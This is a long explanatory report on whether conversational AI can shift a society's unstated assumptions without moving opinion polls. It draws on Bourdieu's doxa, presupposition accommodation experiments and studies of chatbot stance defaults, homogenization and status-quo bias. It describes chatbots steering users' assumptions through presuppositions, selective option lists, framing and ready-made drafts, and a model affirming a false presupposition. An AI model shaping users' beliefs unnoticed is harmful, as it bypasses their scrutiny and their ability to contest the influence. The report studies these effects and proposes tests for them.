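# Can conversational AI shift what a society takes for granted without changing stated opinions?

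## What does it mean for a society to take something for granted?

Conversational AI is software that answers people in ordinary language. Most people meet it as a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to produce more of it. Much of the research on chatbots and the public is about whether a chatbot can change someone's opinion. But people also rely on assumptions that they seldom state and almost never defend, such as which issues matter or what counts as normal. Chatbots might change those assumptions without changing the results of opinion polls. Whether that could happen depends on what such an assumption is and whether anyone could tell that it had changed. Sociologists were studying both questions decades before chatbots existed.

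### A change that no poll records

Governments and unions argue over whether the state pension should start at 62, 65 or 67. Hardly anyone in these arguments defends the idea that working life should end at a set age, the same for a roofer and a notary, but both sides have to assume it to argue about the number. It is a background assumption, something a person relies on in thinking or acting without stating or defending it.

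Suppose a polling company asks every year whether the pension age should rise, and every year 60% of people say no. Over fifteen years, people's idea of what is normal in late life changes. At the start, a man still working at 68 has to explain himself to his neighbours. By the end, the neighbours ask a man who retires at 65 whether he is ill. The poll still shows 60% against because people want their pension early, whatever they now think is normal at 65. Nobody argued for the change, but a minister who wants to trim pensions for the under-70s will now meet less resistance, and a roofer with bad knees may feel that retiring is a personal failing.

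Drift is a gradual change of this sort in a population's background assumptions. The company could have detected it by asking at what age most people stop working, but it had no particular reason to ask because nobody was arguing about that.

### Doxa, orthodoxy and heterodoxy

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the Greek word doxa for what a society treats as self-evident and therefore does not discuss. He developed the idea in *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (English translation 1977), which draws on the life of Kabyle peasants in Algeria. *A Review of Pierre Bourdieu's Outline of a Theory of Practice* (Acciaioli, 1981) quotes at length a passage in which Bourdieu describes an extreme case. The categories in which people think match almost perfectly the way their society sorts them by sex, age and work, so that "the natural and social world appears as self-evident". People's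 hopes adjust to their chances. They experience this adjustment as a sense of reality, and by acting on it they keep the arrangement going.

Doxa in this sense includes how people act as well as the beliefs they leave unexamined, as Bourdieu's account of gifts shows. As Acciaioli retells it, someone who repays a gift at once with a thing of equal value has made a swap, and someone who promises repayment on a fixed date has taken out a loan. To keep the exchange a gift, the receiver has to wait and then give something different. Everyone involved can see that gifts are returned, but the practice works only as long as they don't treat it as repayment. People therefore express the assumption through the timing of what they do, and they might never put it into words. In *Doxa and Common Life*, Bourdieu gave the literary critic Terry Eagleton much the same reason for avoiding the word "ideology".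 The word suggests that people hold false ideas in their heads, whereas in his view they accept many things without knowing them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had a related notion, the lifeworld, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes as a stock of cultural knowledge, already familiar to everyone, that makes mutual understanding possible.

People no longer simply take the arrangement for granted once somebody says aloud that it could be otherwise. A campaigner who calls a fixed retirement age discrimination holds a heterodox belief. A union official who replies that workers fought for that age holds an orthodox one. Orthodoxy and heterodoxy are opposed, but unlike doxa, both involve knowing that other people might think differently. The official may defend exactly what everyone silently assumed a year earlier, but it is now a position that needs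 reasons. Defenders of orthodoxy would like to restore what Bourdieu called "the primal state of innocence of doxa" (quoted in Birkenshaw 2026, *Thinking with Bourdieu*).

Bourdieu's readers disagree about whether he explained how doxa changes. Acciaioli thought that the *Outline* described a closed system that could be disturbed only by contact with other ways of life or by the arrival of writing, with its lists and tables. Fowler (2020), in *Pierre Bourdieu on social transformation*, replies to many such critics that Bourdieu did have a theory of change, built on crises and on "prophets", religious or secular, who preach a heresy at the right moment. Her main example is France in May 1968, when a conflict inside the universities spread to factories and the media. For a while, people lost their ordinary expectations about the future, and students began to address their professors with the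 familiar "tu".

That kind of change happens openly, and a pollster could hardly miss it. Neither reading explains much about how one unspoken assumption could replace another without dispute, as in the pension example. Bourdieu's theory therefore provides terms for describing silent drift but little reason to expect it. Acciaioli's remark about writing comes closest to giving one, since it treats a new way of storing and arranging words as a possible cause.

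Acciaioli also objects that Bourdieu treats all members of a group as if they had the same dispositions, when people belong to several groups whose interests conflict. The objection is stronger for a modern country than for a Kabyle village. Most people may not notice an assumption that others resent, so the degree to which a society takes something for granted depends on how many people do so and how firmly.

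### What an opinion poll leaves out

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, a lecture from January 1972, Bourdieu (1973) argued that pollsters assume that everyone can produce an opinion and that all opinions carry the same weight. By asking everyone the same questions, they also assume that the public agrees on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu's evidence on this last point came from a study of French attitudes to education. His team searched the polling institutes' files for every question on the subject and found fewer than twenty from 1960 to 1963 and more than two hundred from the period after May 1968. Pollsters became interested when education turned into a political problem, and then they asked mostly about what worried the government. They asked very often whether politics should enter the secondary schools, but very rarely whether the curriculum or the teaching should change.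 Bourdieu does not report how many questions the institutes asked in total, so some of the tenfold rise may reflect a growing industry. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone who hopes to follow doxa through polls. If pollsters ask about a subject only after people have started to fight over it, polls can't provide a measurement from the time when everyone took it for granted.

Bourdieu also thought that people answer from different starting points. Some apply political categories, while others draw on what he called a class ethos, implicit values absorbed in childhood. He compared questions about manners and morals, such as whether married couples should have sexual independence, with questions about power, such as whether teachers should strike when their jobs are threatened. People of higher social rank were more likely to give the liberal answer to the moral questions and less likely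 to give it to the questions about power. A researcher who saw only the answers to the moral questions would conclude that the working class was authoritarian. An answer does not reveal the assumption behind it, because two people can give the same answer on different grounds, and one person can keep giving it for years while the grounds change.

Non-answers matter too. In one of Bourdieu's examples, 20% of people support the government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not reply. If a newspaper drops the 30%, reported opposition rises to 71%. Bourdieu also found that women declined to answer more often than men, and that the gap widened as questions became more political. He took this as a sign that many people have leanings they have never put into words.

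His title overstates his argument, as he acknowledges. He considers polls useful to social science if researchers handle them carefully, and his remedy for a crude question about an education minister was a questionnaire of at least sixty items. He does not address a problem that more items cannot solve. Asking a person whether working life should have an end date turns the end date into a matter of opinion, at least for that minute. Researchers therefore usually have to study background assumptions indirectly.

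### Five things that researchers can study

No questionnaire measures doxa as such. Researchers can break the idea into narrower parts, though, and five of these have methods of their own.

Issue salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how important it seems. It bears directly on Bourdieu's complaint because it concerns which questions people think are worth asking. If people stop naming pensions unprompted as a problem, pensions have become less salient, even if nobody's view of them has changed. But salience is an ambiguous guide to doxa. The issues people name most are the ones in dispute, and people may leave an issue out because they regard it as settled or because they have forgotten it.

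What people think is normal depends partly on what they think is common. A prevalence estimate is a person's guess at how common something is, such as what share of 68-year-olds have a job. These estimates are convenient because researchers can often compare them with a true figure. But a respondent may make up the number on the spot and never rely on it again, and people can find something outrageous even when they know it is common.

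Perceived norms are beliefs about what others do or approve of, as distinct from what one approves of oneself. Bourdieu describes an experiment in which ten people compared two pieces of metal of equal length. The researchers then took nine of them aside and told them to say that the lengths differed. After hearing the others, the tenth said that the pieces no longer seemed quite the same to him. Bourdieu gives no further results, so the example illustrates how views form in company but proves little by itself. One weakness of perceived norms as a measure of doxa is that people can see a norm clearly and resent it. For example, an employee who stays on past 65 only because colleagues would disapprove of leaving knows there is an alternative.

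A fourth part is the default, the example or option that comes to mind first. People asked to picture a pensioner imagine someone of a certain age doing certain things. When they plan their own later years, one plan comes to mind first, and they need a reason to choose another. Of the five parts, this is probably the closest to what Bourdieu meant, because the person asserts nothing. But people may think of other possibilities too, and many will drop a default as soon as somebody mentions an alternative.

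A society's assumptions also show in the words and distinctions people have available. "Early retirement" makes sense only if there is a proper time to retire. Bourdieu reports that a student in a far-left movement could distinguish forty-five tendencies to the left of the Unified Socialist Party, a small French party, where a middle-level executive saw none. The executive could not have held an opinion about the differences between them. But vocabulary also follows fashion, and people may adopt a new word for an old assumption or understand something well without having a word for it.

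None of the five shows whether a person can imagine things being otherwise, which is the core of doxa. They can also change separately. For example, a person's estimate of how many 68-year-olds work could rise while their mental picture of a pensioner stayed the same. An experiment that finds a change in one of the five therefore needs further evidence to show a change in what a society takes for granted.

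### When assumptions and opinions move separately

Stated opinions are the positions people give when asked directly. They can change or stay the same, and so can background assumptions, which makes four possible combinations.

| Background assumptions | Stated opinions | The retirement age as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | People expect a common retirement age, and 60% oppose raising it, as before. |
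| Unchanged | Changed | More people accept 67. They still expect a common age. This is ordinary persuasion. |
| Changed | Changed | A campaign against fixed ages divides the public, and the poll answers move. |
| Changed | Unchanged | People stop expecting a common age, and 60% still oppose raising it. This is drift behind a flat poll. |

The bottom row is the case this report asks about, in which chatbots shift what a society takes for granted without changing stated opinions. A pollster who asks only about the pension age could not tell it from the top row. The difference may emerge later, however. Bourdieu argues, without giving figures, that polls forecast elections well in quiet times but fail in a crisis, because people who had only leanings must suddenly choose between groups that have positions. If he is right, a drift that did not appear in the polls could show up years later as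 an abrupt swing.

The bottom row matters because people can contest an influence only if they notice it. A voter who hears a politician argue for a later pension can disagree, look up the numbers or vote for someone else, but one who has slowly come to find it odd that anyone stops working at 65 has nobody to answer. Bourdieu thought power "is only realized when it is fully concealed", and he advised opposition parties to help people produce their own questions instead of supplying them with answers. Still, an unnoticed influence is not necessarily harmful. People pick up most of their assumptions from parents and neighbours without noticing, and could not get through a day without them. Some drift is surely for the better, but people cannot judge whether it is if they do not notice it.

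### How to tell whether something caused a change

In the pension example, chatbots could have spread during the same fifteen years in which people lived longer and pensions perhaps lost some of their value. To attribute the change to chatbots, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

The most dependable way is random assignment. Researchers recruit, say, 2,000 people and toss a coin for each. Those who get heads discuss retirement plans with a chatbot for a month, and the rest do not. Because only the coin decides, the two groups will be alike on average in age, health, politics and traits that nobody thought to measure. The group without the chatbot shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. Chance still produces small differences, which shrink as the groups grow.

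Researchers cannot randomly decide who uses chatbots across a whole country or keep an experiment running for fifteen years. Often they have only a correlation, a measure of how closely two things go together, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. For example, heavy users of chatbots might give higher estimates of how many 68-year-olds work. The chatbots could be the cause, but heavy users could also be younger and know few pensioners, or people who already expect to work late in life could be keener to learn new software.

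To compare effects across studies that use different scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. Suppose people rate the importance of pensions from 0 to 10, and the SD of their answers is 2. If the chatbot group averages 5.4 and the comparison group 5.0, the effect is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, the average member of the chatbot group then rates pensions higher than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. If people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the SD is 50 percentage points, so an effect of 0.1 SD means 5 points.

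A finding that stated opinions stayed the same needs as much scrutiny as a finding that assumptions changed. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points in either direction, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than 4, so a real 2-point shift in stated opinion could easily go undetected. Anyone who claims that assumptions changed while opinions did not therefore needs samples large enough to show that opinions stayed the same.

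## How can a conversation change an assumption without arguing for it?

Nobody argued for the change in the pension example. A chatbot could cause that kind of change in several ways, and one ordinary request can illustrate them all. Suppose a woman of 52 writes that her father is 81, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter, and asks what she should do. The reply advises her to ask about night cover when she chooses a care provider. It lists visiting carers, assisted living and a residential home, warns her about caregiver burnout, and ends by offering to draft a message to her brother about sharing the cost.

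This is sensible advice. If a pollster asked her that evening whether children should look after their elderly parents, she would probably answer as she would have a week earlier. But all of the advice assumes that a family arranges and pays for care. Her grandmother may have assumed that a frail parent moves in with a daughter, and the reply contains no argument against that.

### How a presupposition joins the common ground

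A presupposition is something a sentence treats as already accepted, without asserting it. "When you choose a care provider" presupposes that the listener will choose one. In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explains how people come to share a presupposition that only one of them held before. The common ground of a conversation is what everyone in it accepts for the purposes of the conversation and believes the others accept too.

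In his example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister. But a competent speaker would say this only if she took it for granted that she had one, so Bob learns that Alice does. He also assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, so he comes to believe it too. Now both of them believe it and each knows that the other does, so it is part of their common ground, although Alice never asserted it.

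Another philosopher, David Lewis, had named this process accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). When someone says something that requires a presupposition, the conversation takes on that presupposition, within certain limits and provided that nobody objects. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four bad pitches. If he walks after three, he has made a mistake, and the count stays at three. In a conversation, the shared presuppositions tend to change to make whatever people say acceptable.

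The daughter has less reason to believe the chatbot than Bob has to believe Alice, who is an authority on her own family. The chatbot is not an authority on the daughter's father, so she would believe its presupposition only if she supposed that its replies reflect how families usually handle such things. She will suppose this if she thinks the chatbot is well informed. If she doesn't, she may still go along with the presupposition during the conversation, because accepting something in Stalnaker's sense does not require believing it. She could discuss care providers for ten minutes and then ring her brother about the spare room. Common ground is therefore much weaker than doxa, and accommodation matters here only if some of what people accept in a conversation stays with them afterwards.

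Accommodation works best for content that a listener finds unremarkable. Stalnaker borrows the example of a daughter who mentions to her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, when he has never heard of a fiancé. He will want to talk about the fiancé. Accommodation could therefore change an assumption in small steps, but it would probably fail with a large change.

Accommodation would mainly affect perceived norms and prevalence estimates, two of the five components of doxa. The phrase "the guilt most families feel when they move a parent into care," for example, presupposes that most families feel this guilt. Lewis's account also covers what is permissible. A master who tells a slave that something is allowed makes it allowed by saying so. A chatbot has no such power over the daughter, but if she asks whether it is all right to put her father in a home, she is inviting that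 kind of ruling.

### Do people check what a sentence presupposes?

Psychologists have long suspected that people check presupposed content less carefully than asserted content. The best-known demonstration is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. But the original experiment never compared the question with an assertion of the same mistake, so it does not settle the matter, as Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presupposition*. In a 1975 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film without a school bus in it, then asked some whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus and others whether they had seen a school bus. A week later, more of the first group wrongly reported a bus. Giunta and colleagues object that the first question directs attention to the children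 and the second to the bus, which could explain the difference by itself.

Giunta and colleagues tried to remove these flaws. They showed 86 Italian students a cartoon about a cat and then played them 20 sentences about it, six of which contained the false details under study. Each student heard some false details as assertions ("There were combs, and the cat didn't like them") and others as presuppositions ("The cat did not like the combs"). The students then answered "true", "false" or "I don't know". A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For details like the combs, presupposing the falsehood rather than asserting it lowered the average score by about 0.3, as if roughly one answer in six had changed from right to wrong.

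A week later, the students judged plain assertions of the same false details without seeing the cartoon again. They scored 0.22 to 0.24 lower on details first presented in a "when" clause, such as "when the cat scratches its nose", than on details first presented as assertions. For phrases like "the combs", the gap was at most 0.18, and chance could explain it. The daughter's "when you choose a care provider" uses a "when" clause, the form with the more durable effect. Still, the details were trivial, and the students had no reason to care about them. The experiment also had no group that was never given the false details, so it compares two ways of introducing them and does not show how many errors the students would have made anyway.

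Other experiments support this. Baker and Wagner had people judge 64 spoken sentences and found that they reported a false fact less often when it was in a subordinate clause. In *Recalling presupposed information* (2023), Masia and colleagues concluded that people process phrases like "the combs" less attentively than verbs of change such as "stop", so the effect depends on the wording.

*Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* reports the experiments closest to real persuasion. In three studies with 124, 83 and 76 German speakers, people read advertisements or political statements and rated how persuasive they were from 1 to 7. Some versions contained a word that presupposed something, such as "too", "again" or a verb like "know", which presupposes that what follows is true. These versions scored 0.23, 0.33 and 0.59 points higher (roughly 0.15,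 0.2 and 0.5 SD) when the preceding sentence had not already given the presupposed information. When it had, the advantage disappeared, and for "again" it reversed. New information seems to be more persuasive when it is presented as already known.

These ratings measure how persuasive readers found a text, not whether they adopted the presupposition. The third study also tracked eye movements, and people spent longer reading sentences with a new presupposition, about 3.8 seconds compared with 2.6. That doesn't fit well with the idea that presupposed content goes unchallenged because people barely process it. Perhaps readers put the extra effort into understanding the sentence and have less left for asking whether it is true, but the study did not test this.

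Researchers would first have to establish that chatbot replies contain such presuppositions. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) shows one way to do this, by searching both kinds of text for "ideologically loaded" presuppositions. An experiment could then give three groups the same advice, with the assumption presupposed, asserted or absent, and ask them some weeks later what most families do. If the group given the presupposed version answered like the group given no assumption, accommodation would have had no lasting effect.

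### Which options a reply lists

The daughter's reply names three options. It does not mention that her father could move in with her, that she could move in with him, or that a neighbour might look in twice a day. It doesn't presuppose that these are bad ideas either, so there is nothing to object to and Lewis's proviso about objecting does not help.

Lewis's paper suggests how repeated mention could matter. He imagines himself in a room with a cat called Bruce, so that "the cat" means Bruce. He talks for a while about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, and by the end "the cat" means Albert, although Bruce is still dashing about the room. Talking about something makes it the first thing a general word brings to mind. In the same way, if the daughter discusses residential homes and visiting carers for half an hour, "care" may come to mean those things.

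Selection would therefore change defaults first, and would also change salience if the same problems kept appearing on the lists. Lewis was describing a single conversation, however, and by the next morning "the cat" would presumably refer to Bruce again. To test for a lasting effect, researchers could randomly vary which options a chatbot lists, then ask users a month later what a friend in the same position might do. If users named the omitted options as often as the listed ones, selection would have had no lasting effect on their defaults.

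Leaflets and family doctors' advice also include only some of the options, and the daughter may already know of others. She may have watched her mother nurse a grandparent at home, for example, and so would think of that option even if no one listed it. Selection should have the most effect on people who have few examples of their own, perhaps because no one close to them has needed care before.

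### Frames and words

Two replies could list the same options and contain only true statements but still differ in framing, which means emphasizing some aspects of a matter over others. One reply might begin with the risk of another fall and go on to alarms and grab rails. Another might begin with what the father wants to keep doing for himself. When the daughter compares the options, she will probably think about safety if she has read the first reply and about independence if she has read the second.

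Framing affects which considerations come to mind most readily. Unlike silent drift, a strong frame may well change what people say when asked directly, which an opinion poll can detect. The effect is silent when people keep their answer but change their reasons for it. A researcher could look for this by asking people to explain a later decision in their own words. If those who had seen a frame emphasizing safety mentioned safety no more often than the others, the frame's effect would have worn off.

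People who talk to each other also tend to settle on the same words, because it saves effort and shows that they mean the same thing. The daughter wrote about "looking after Dad". The reply mentioned "caregiver burnout" and "respite care", and if she wants to know what respite care costs, she will use the term herself. Respite means relief from a burden, so with the term comes a distinction between care and a break from it. A weekend when her brother takes over becomes a break, where her grandmother might have called it the brother's turn. Adopting terms in this way would affect the words and distinctions people have available. It matters little if she uses the term only in the chat window. A study of spoken language, described later, tried to find out whether such words also turn up in conversations with other people.

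Alignment also works in the other direction, when a chatbot accepts a user's assumptions. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) tested several language models on questions with blatantly false presuppositions about German politics. One question was whether the right-wing party AfD resented that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at a rival party's conference. A Llama model replied that the party had taken it badly. If the daughter had asked how to get the spare room ready for her father, a model that behaved like this would presumably have taken the move for granted and advised her on handrails. To the extent that chatbots accept users' assumptions, they help keep existing assumptions in place instead of causing them to drift.

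### Sending a ready-made draft

The daughter accepts the offer to write a message to her brother. The draft proposes a call to discuss "Dad's care options" and a fair way to split the costs. She changes the greeting and sends it. She could have rewritten the rest, but that would have taken effort, and nothing in it was wrong.

She is now the speaker rather than the listener. Her brother reads a message from her that presupposes paid care, and he has good reason to think she knows their father's situation. He can easily accept the presupposition from her, though it was doubtful whether she would accept it from the chatbot. This is spillover, influence on someone who did not use the chatbot, and he may never learn that software wrote the draft. She has also committed herself a little, since he will now expect her to talk about providers and costs.

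A draft is literally a default, and it can also change a perceived norm, because the brother now thinks his sister regards paid care as normal. To find out whether drafts influence the assumptions in people's messages, researchers can compare messages that began as drafts with messages that similar people wrote unaided. If users edited the drafts until both sets of messages rested on the same assumptions, the drafts would only have saved them typing. Experiments with writing assistants, described in a later section, come close to this design.

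### Norms as learned predictions

The mechanisms described so far concern what one conversation might leave behind. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers an account of how such traces could turn into an assumption. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, model a person as something like a language model. In a given situation, the person predicts what "a person such as I" does and then does it.

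The theory distinguishes two kinds of norm. An explicit norm, such as a law or a proverb, is one people can state, and they have to call it to mind for it to guide them. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is one they can't state precisely. In the model, an implicit norm is part of the learned connections that produce the prediction, rather than a separate rule. This is why following it feels obvious and why people struggle to give reasons for it. The idea is close to what Bourdieu meant by doxa.

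Unlike Bourdieu's theory, this one gives a reason to expect silent change. An argument affects what a person is deliberating about, but the connections shift only as examples accumulate. The authors write, "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection." In their view, a sound argument is no more likely than an unsound one to shift an implicit norm. For example, they note that a language model trained only on material from 1950 would absorb different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025.

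The theory represents the influence of past examples as a weight of precedent. A person becomes more likely to do a new thing as *f* rises, where *f* is the fraction of relevant cases they remember in which people did it. Suppose the daughter remembers 40 families with a frail parent, 10 of which paid for care, so *f* is 0.25. If she then reads about ten more families who paid, *f* rises to 20 out of 50, or 0.4. A single reply describing one such family would have raised it only to 11 out of 41, or about 0.27.

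This arithmetic assumes that a case in a chatbot's reply counts as much as a family she knows, which the theory does not establish. The theory also contains other reasons for caution. Adults' connections change slowly. A single actor who departs from a convention sets only a weak precedent, so changing one usually takes many people acting together. By the theory's definition, a norm exists because people in general praise, frown or gossip in a consistent way, and a reply that presupposes paid care does not stop the neighbours from doing so.

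According to an earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), one person's behaviour can change what is appropriate within a family but not among strangers. The daughter's message might therefore change what she and her brother expect of each other long before it affected what their town expects of daughters. Whether many such families would change in the same direction depends on how similar chatbots' replies are, which is the subject of the next section.

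The 2026 paper presents no new experiments. It argues that the model accounts for familiar facts about norms with fewer assumptions than theories in which people maximise some reward. The model is hard to disprove with a short study, because researchers who find no effect after one conversation can always attribute that to too little repetition. A fair test would have to run for months, with people randomly assigned to replies that lean one way or the other. If hundreds of these replies left people's predictions about other families unchanged, the model would be wrong about chatbots, though it might still hold elsewhere.

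### Users who push back

This may make the daughter sound too passive. Users argue with chatbots, rephrase their questions until they get something useful, and skip most of a long reply. If she replies that she isn't hiring anyone and asks how to make her own bathroom safe, she removes the presupposition, as Lewis's rule allows.

People also risk less by objecting to a chatbot than to a person. Giunta and colleagues review several explanations of why listeners let presuppositions pass, including some social ones. Challenging what a speaker takes for granted treats the speaker as unfit to talk to, and the challenger risks looking ignorant. A chatbot takes no offence, and nobody is watching. If these social risks are the main reason people let presuppositions pass, they should do so less with a chatbot than with a doctor, which would seriously weaken the idea that chatbots can change assumptions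 this way.

But Stalnaker notes that Bob can reject what Alice said and keep what she presupposed. If he tells her that her sister can take a bus, he still accepts that she has a sister. In the same way, the daughter might reply that a residential home is far too expensive, ask for something cheaper and get a list of day centres. She has disagreed with the chatbot and got her way, but they are still discussing which care to buy. To test the objection, researchers would therefore have to sort the disagreements in real transcripts by whether they concern a proposal or the assumption behind it, not just count them. If users often challenged the assumptions, the objection would be strong.

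The deeper reply to the objection is that people scrutinize claims. Sperber and his colleagues (2010) call the care people take not to be misinformed "epistemic vigilance", and they trace the need for it to the risk that others will deceive. Someone who hears that "residential homes are safer" can ask who says so and why. But a list with an option missing, a choice of emphasis, a new word or a convenient draft may contain no false statement, and an honest source can produce any of them. Presuppositions are the exception because their content could be false, but the experiments found that even they receive less scrutiny, though still some.

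What escapes scrutiny does not always change people. Müller argues in *Pragmatique épistémique des effets présuppositionnels* that accommodation is a problem for vigilance only when it is unconscious and also affects what the person believes. Much of what passes unchecked in a conversation probably doesn't affect people's beliefs, because they forget it. The daughter may not notice that the list left out her spare room, but still think of the room on the drive home.

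## Do chatbots tell everyone the same thing, and do small effects add up?

The daughter is one of many people who ask a chatbot about a frail parent. Whether their conversations could change what a country takes for granted depends partly on how much the replies lean in the same direction. Suppose half the people in a country think that 30% of families pay for care, the other half think that 50% do, and chatbots then move everyone's guess by two points.

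| What the replies do | Lower guess | Higher guess | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 50% | 40% | 20 points |
| Raise everyone's guess | 32% | 52% | 42% | 20 points |
| Push people further the way they already lean | 28% | 52% | 40% | 24 points |
| Pull everyone towards 40% | 32% | 48% | 40% | 16 points |

Only a tilt that all users share moves the average. Random errors largely cancel out, so if 10,000 people each pick up an independent error of about 10 points, the average moves by only about 0.1 points. Replies that follow each user's view divide people, and replies that pull everyone towards one figure make them more alike. A researcher who looked only at averages would miss both changes.

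### Different models, similar defaults

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested in *IssueBench* whether models lean the same way when a user asks for a piece of writing without specifying a position. They collected 3,916 templates from real requests, such as "write a blog about", and combined them with 212 political issues. In November 2024 they gave eight models 1,000 of the templates and had one of the eight, Llama-3.1 70B, classify every text on a scale from entirely positive to entirely negative. Each model took a single stance in at least half of its texts on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so on 180 of the 212. It wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and neutrally about the ethics of abortion.

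The models also took similar stances to each other. On a scale from 0 for identical patterns of stances to 1 for completely different ones, the least similar pair scored 0.02. The clearest exceptions were on Chinese politics, where Qwen, the only model in the test from a mainly Chinese developer, was more favourable to the government than the others.

These are stances on issues that people argue about, so they bear more directly on stated opinions than on doxa. But GPT-4o-mini defaulted to neutrality on 69 of its 180 issues, and a neutral text can also carry assumptions. For example, an even-handed essay on whether to retire at 65 or 67 assumes a fixed retirement age. Users could usually override a default by asking for a positive or negative text, but they can't ask a model to drop an assumption they haven't noticed.

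Newer products seem to differ more, at least on politics. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The news site Hvylya reports a Financial Times analysis in which Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, nudged users towards the centre-right and its main competitors towards the centre-left. But all of them nudged people towards more moderate views, as in the last row of the table.

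Norms of everyday behaviour are closer to doxa than political issues are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four recent models' estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Respondents had rated how acceptable 15 behaviours, such as talking or flirting, were in each of 10 situations, and the models estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations. The models made societies look far too similar, with a standard deviation across societies only 43% to 49% of that in the survey. Their estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter, correlating with the survey results at only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average combination.

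Asking in the local language helped a little. But none of the four models reproduced the difference between Algerian and Saudi answers to the same Arabic questionnaire, whether the researchers asked the models in English or Arabic.

The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. If so, models will do worst on what a society takes for granted, because people have little reason to write it down.

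When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But the ratings were not unusually close to Americans' actual answers. Depending on the model, answers from 3 to 23 other societies were closer. The shared default therefore resembles the models' estimates of American norms more than the norms themselves. The study does not show that this default affects advice. A woman in Algiers who asks for advice about her father, rather than for a rating, may mention details that lead to a more suitable reply.

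### Why models resemble each other

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) attributes the similarity of chatbots' answers to how the models are trained. A language model learns to predict what usually comes next in its training text, so it favours common patterns over rare ones. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its replies, which makes them more helpful but less varied. Different companies use similar data and methods, and the result leans towards the views of educated, well-off people in Western countries.

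Their review also reports that when models polish essays, news articles and posts, the texts become more alike in complexity, and the writer's age, gender or politics become harder to predict from them. In creativity experiments, using ChatGPT helped individuals produce more ideas and describe them in more detail, but it made the ideas across the group less varied.

The article is an opinion piece that argues standardization is a concern, but it acknowledges some benefits. A common style makes it easier to work together and can protect people who write in a dialect that others look down on. The article also notes that researchers lack long-term studies of how relying on language models changes thinking. Its evidence supports the claim that assisted text is more uniform, but does not show that people who use assistance come to share assumptions.

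### A preference for what already exists

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for another bias that chatbots might share, towards keeping things as they are. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example from their study. A political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

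The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented every version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time if the plan already existed and about 34% of the time if it was new, so the rate roughly doubled. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, writes that models were 7.5 times more likely to advise continuing with an existing plan, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Differences between the chatbots accounted for just 6.2% of the variation, so all six largely shared the preference for existing plans.

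In the wind turbine example, a chatbot that tended to answer "no" to any question would have given the same advice. Such a tendency could explain the advice, since the psychology news site PsyPost reports that models given moral dilemmas leaned towards "yes" or "no" depending on how researchers worded the question, while people did not. The models also preferred inaction more strongly than people did. The Waterloo researchers worded each dilemma in two ways, which may have reduced the problem.

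The chatbots' preference for the status quo may not extend to everyday advice. The study also included questions about recipes and home heating, and the answers to these showed no clear preference of this kind. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the preference was most obvious in policymaking.

A chatbot's preference for existing arrangements should slow drift when the prompt describes those arrangements, as the researchers' prompts did. The chatbot would then favour family care where families look after their parents and paid care where they pay for it. But the daughter did not describe how families in her town arrange care, and few people would, since everyone around them takes it for granted. A chatbot then has to assume an arrangement, and the findings on everyday norms suggest that it might assume something close to its estimates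 for the United States. In a country with other habits, a preference for existing arrangements could therefore promote change. Researchers could test this conjecture by leaving the existing arrangement out of the prompt and varying only the country.

### What text loses as it passes between models

People increasingly read text that more than one model has handled, such as a news report that one model summarizes and another rewrites for a different audience. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to pass on the important parts, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 100 steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

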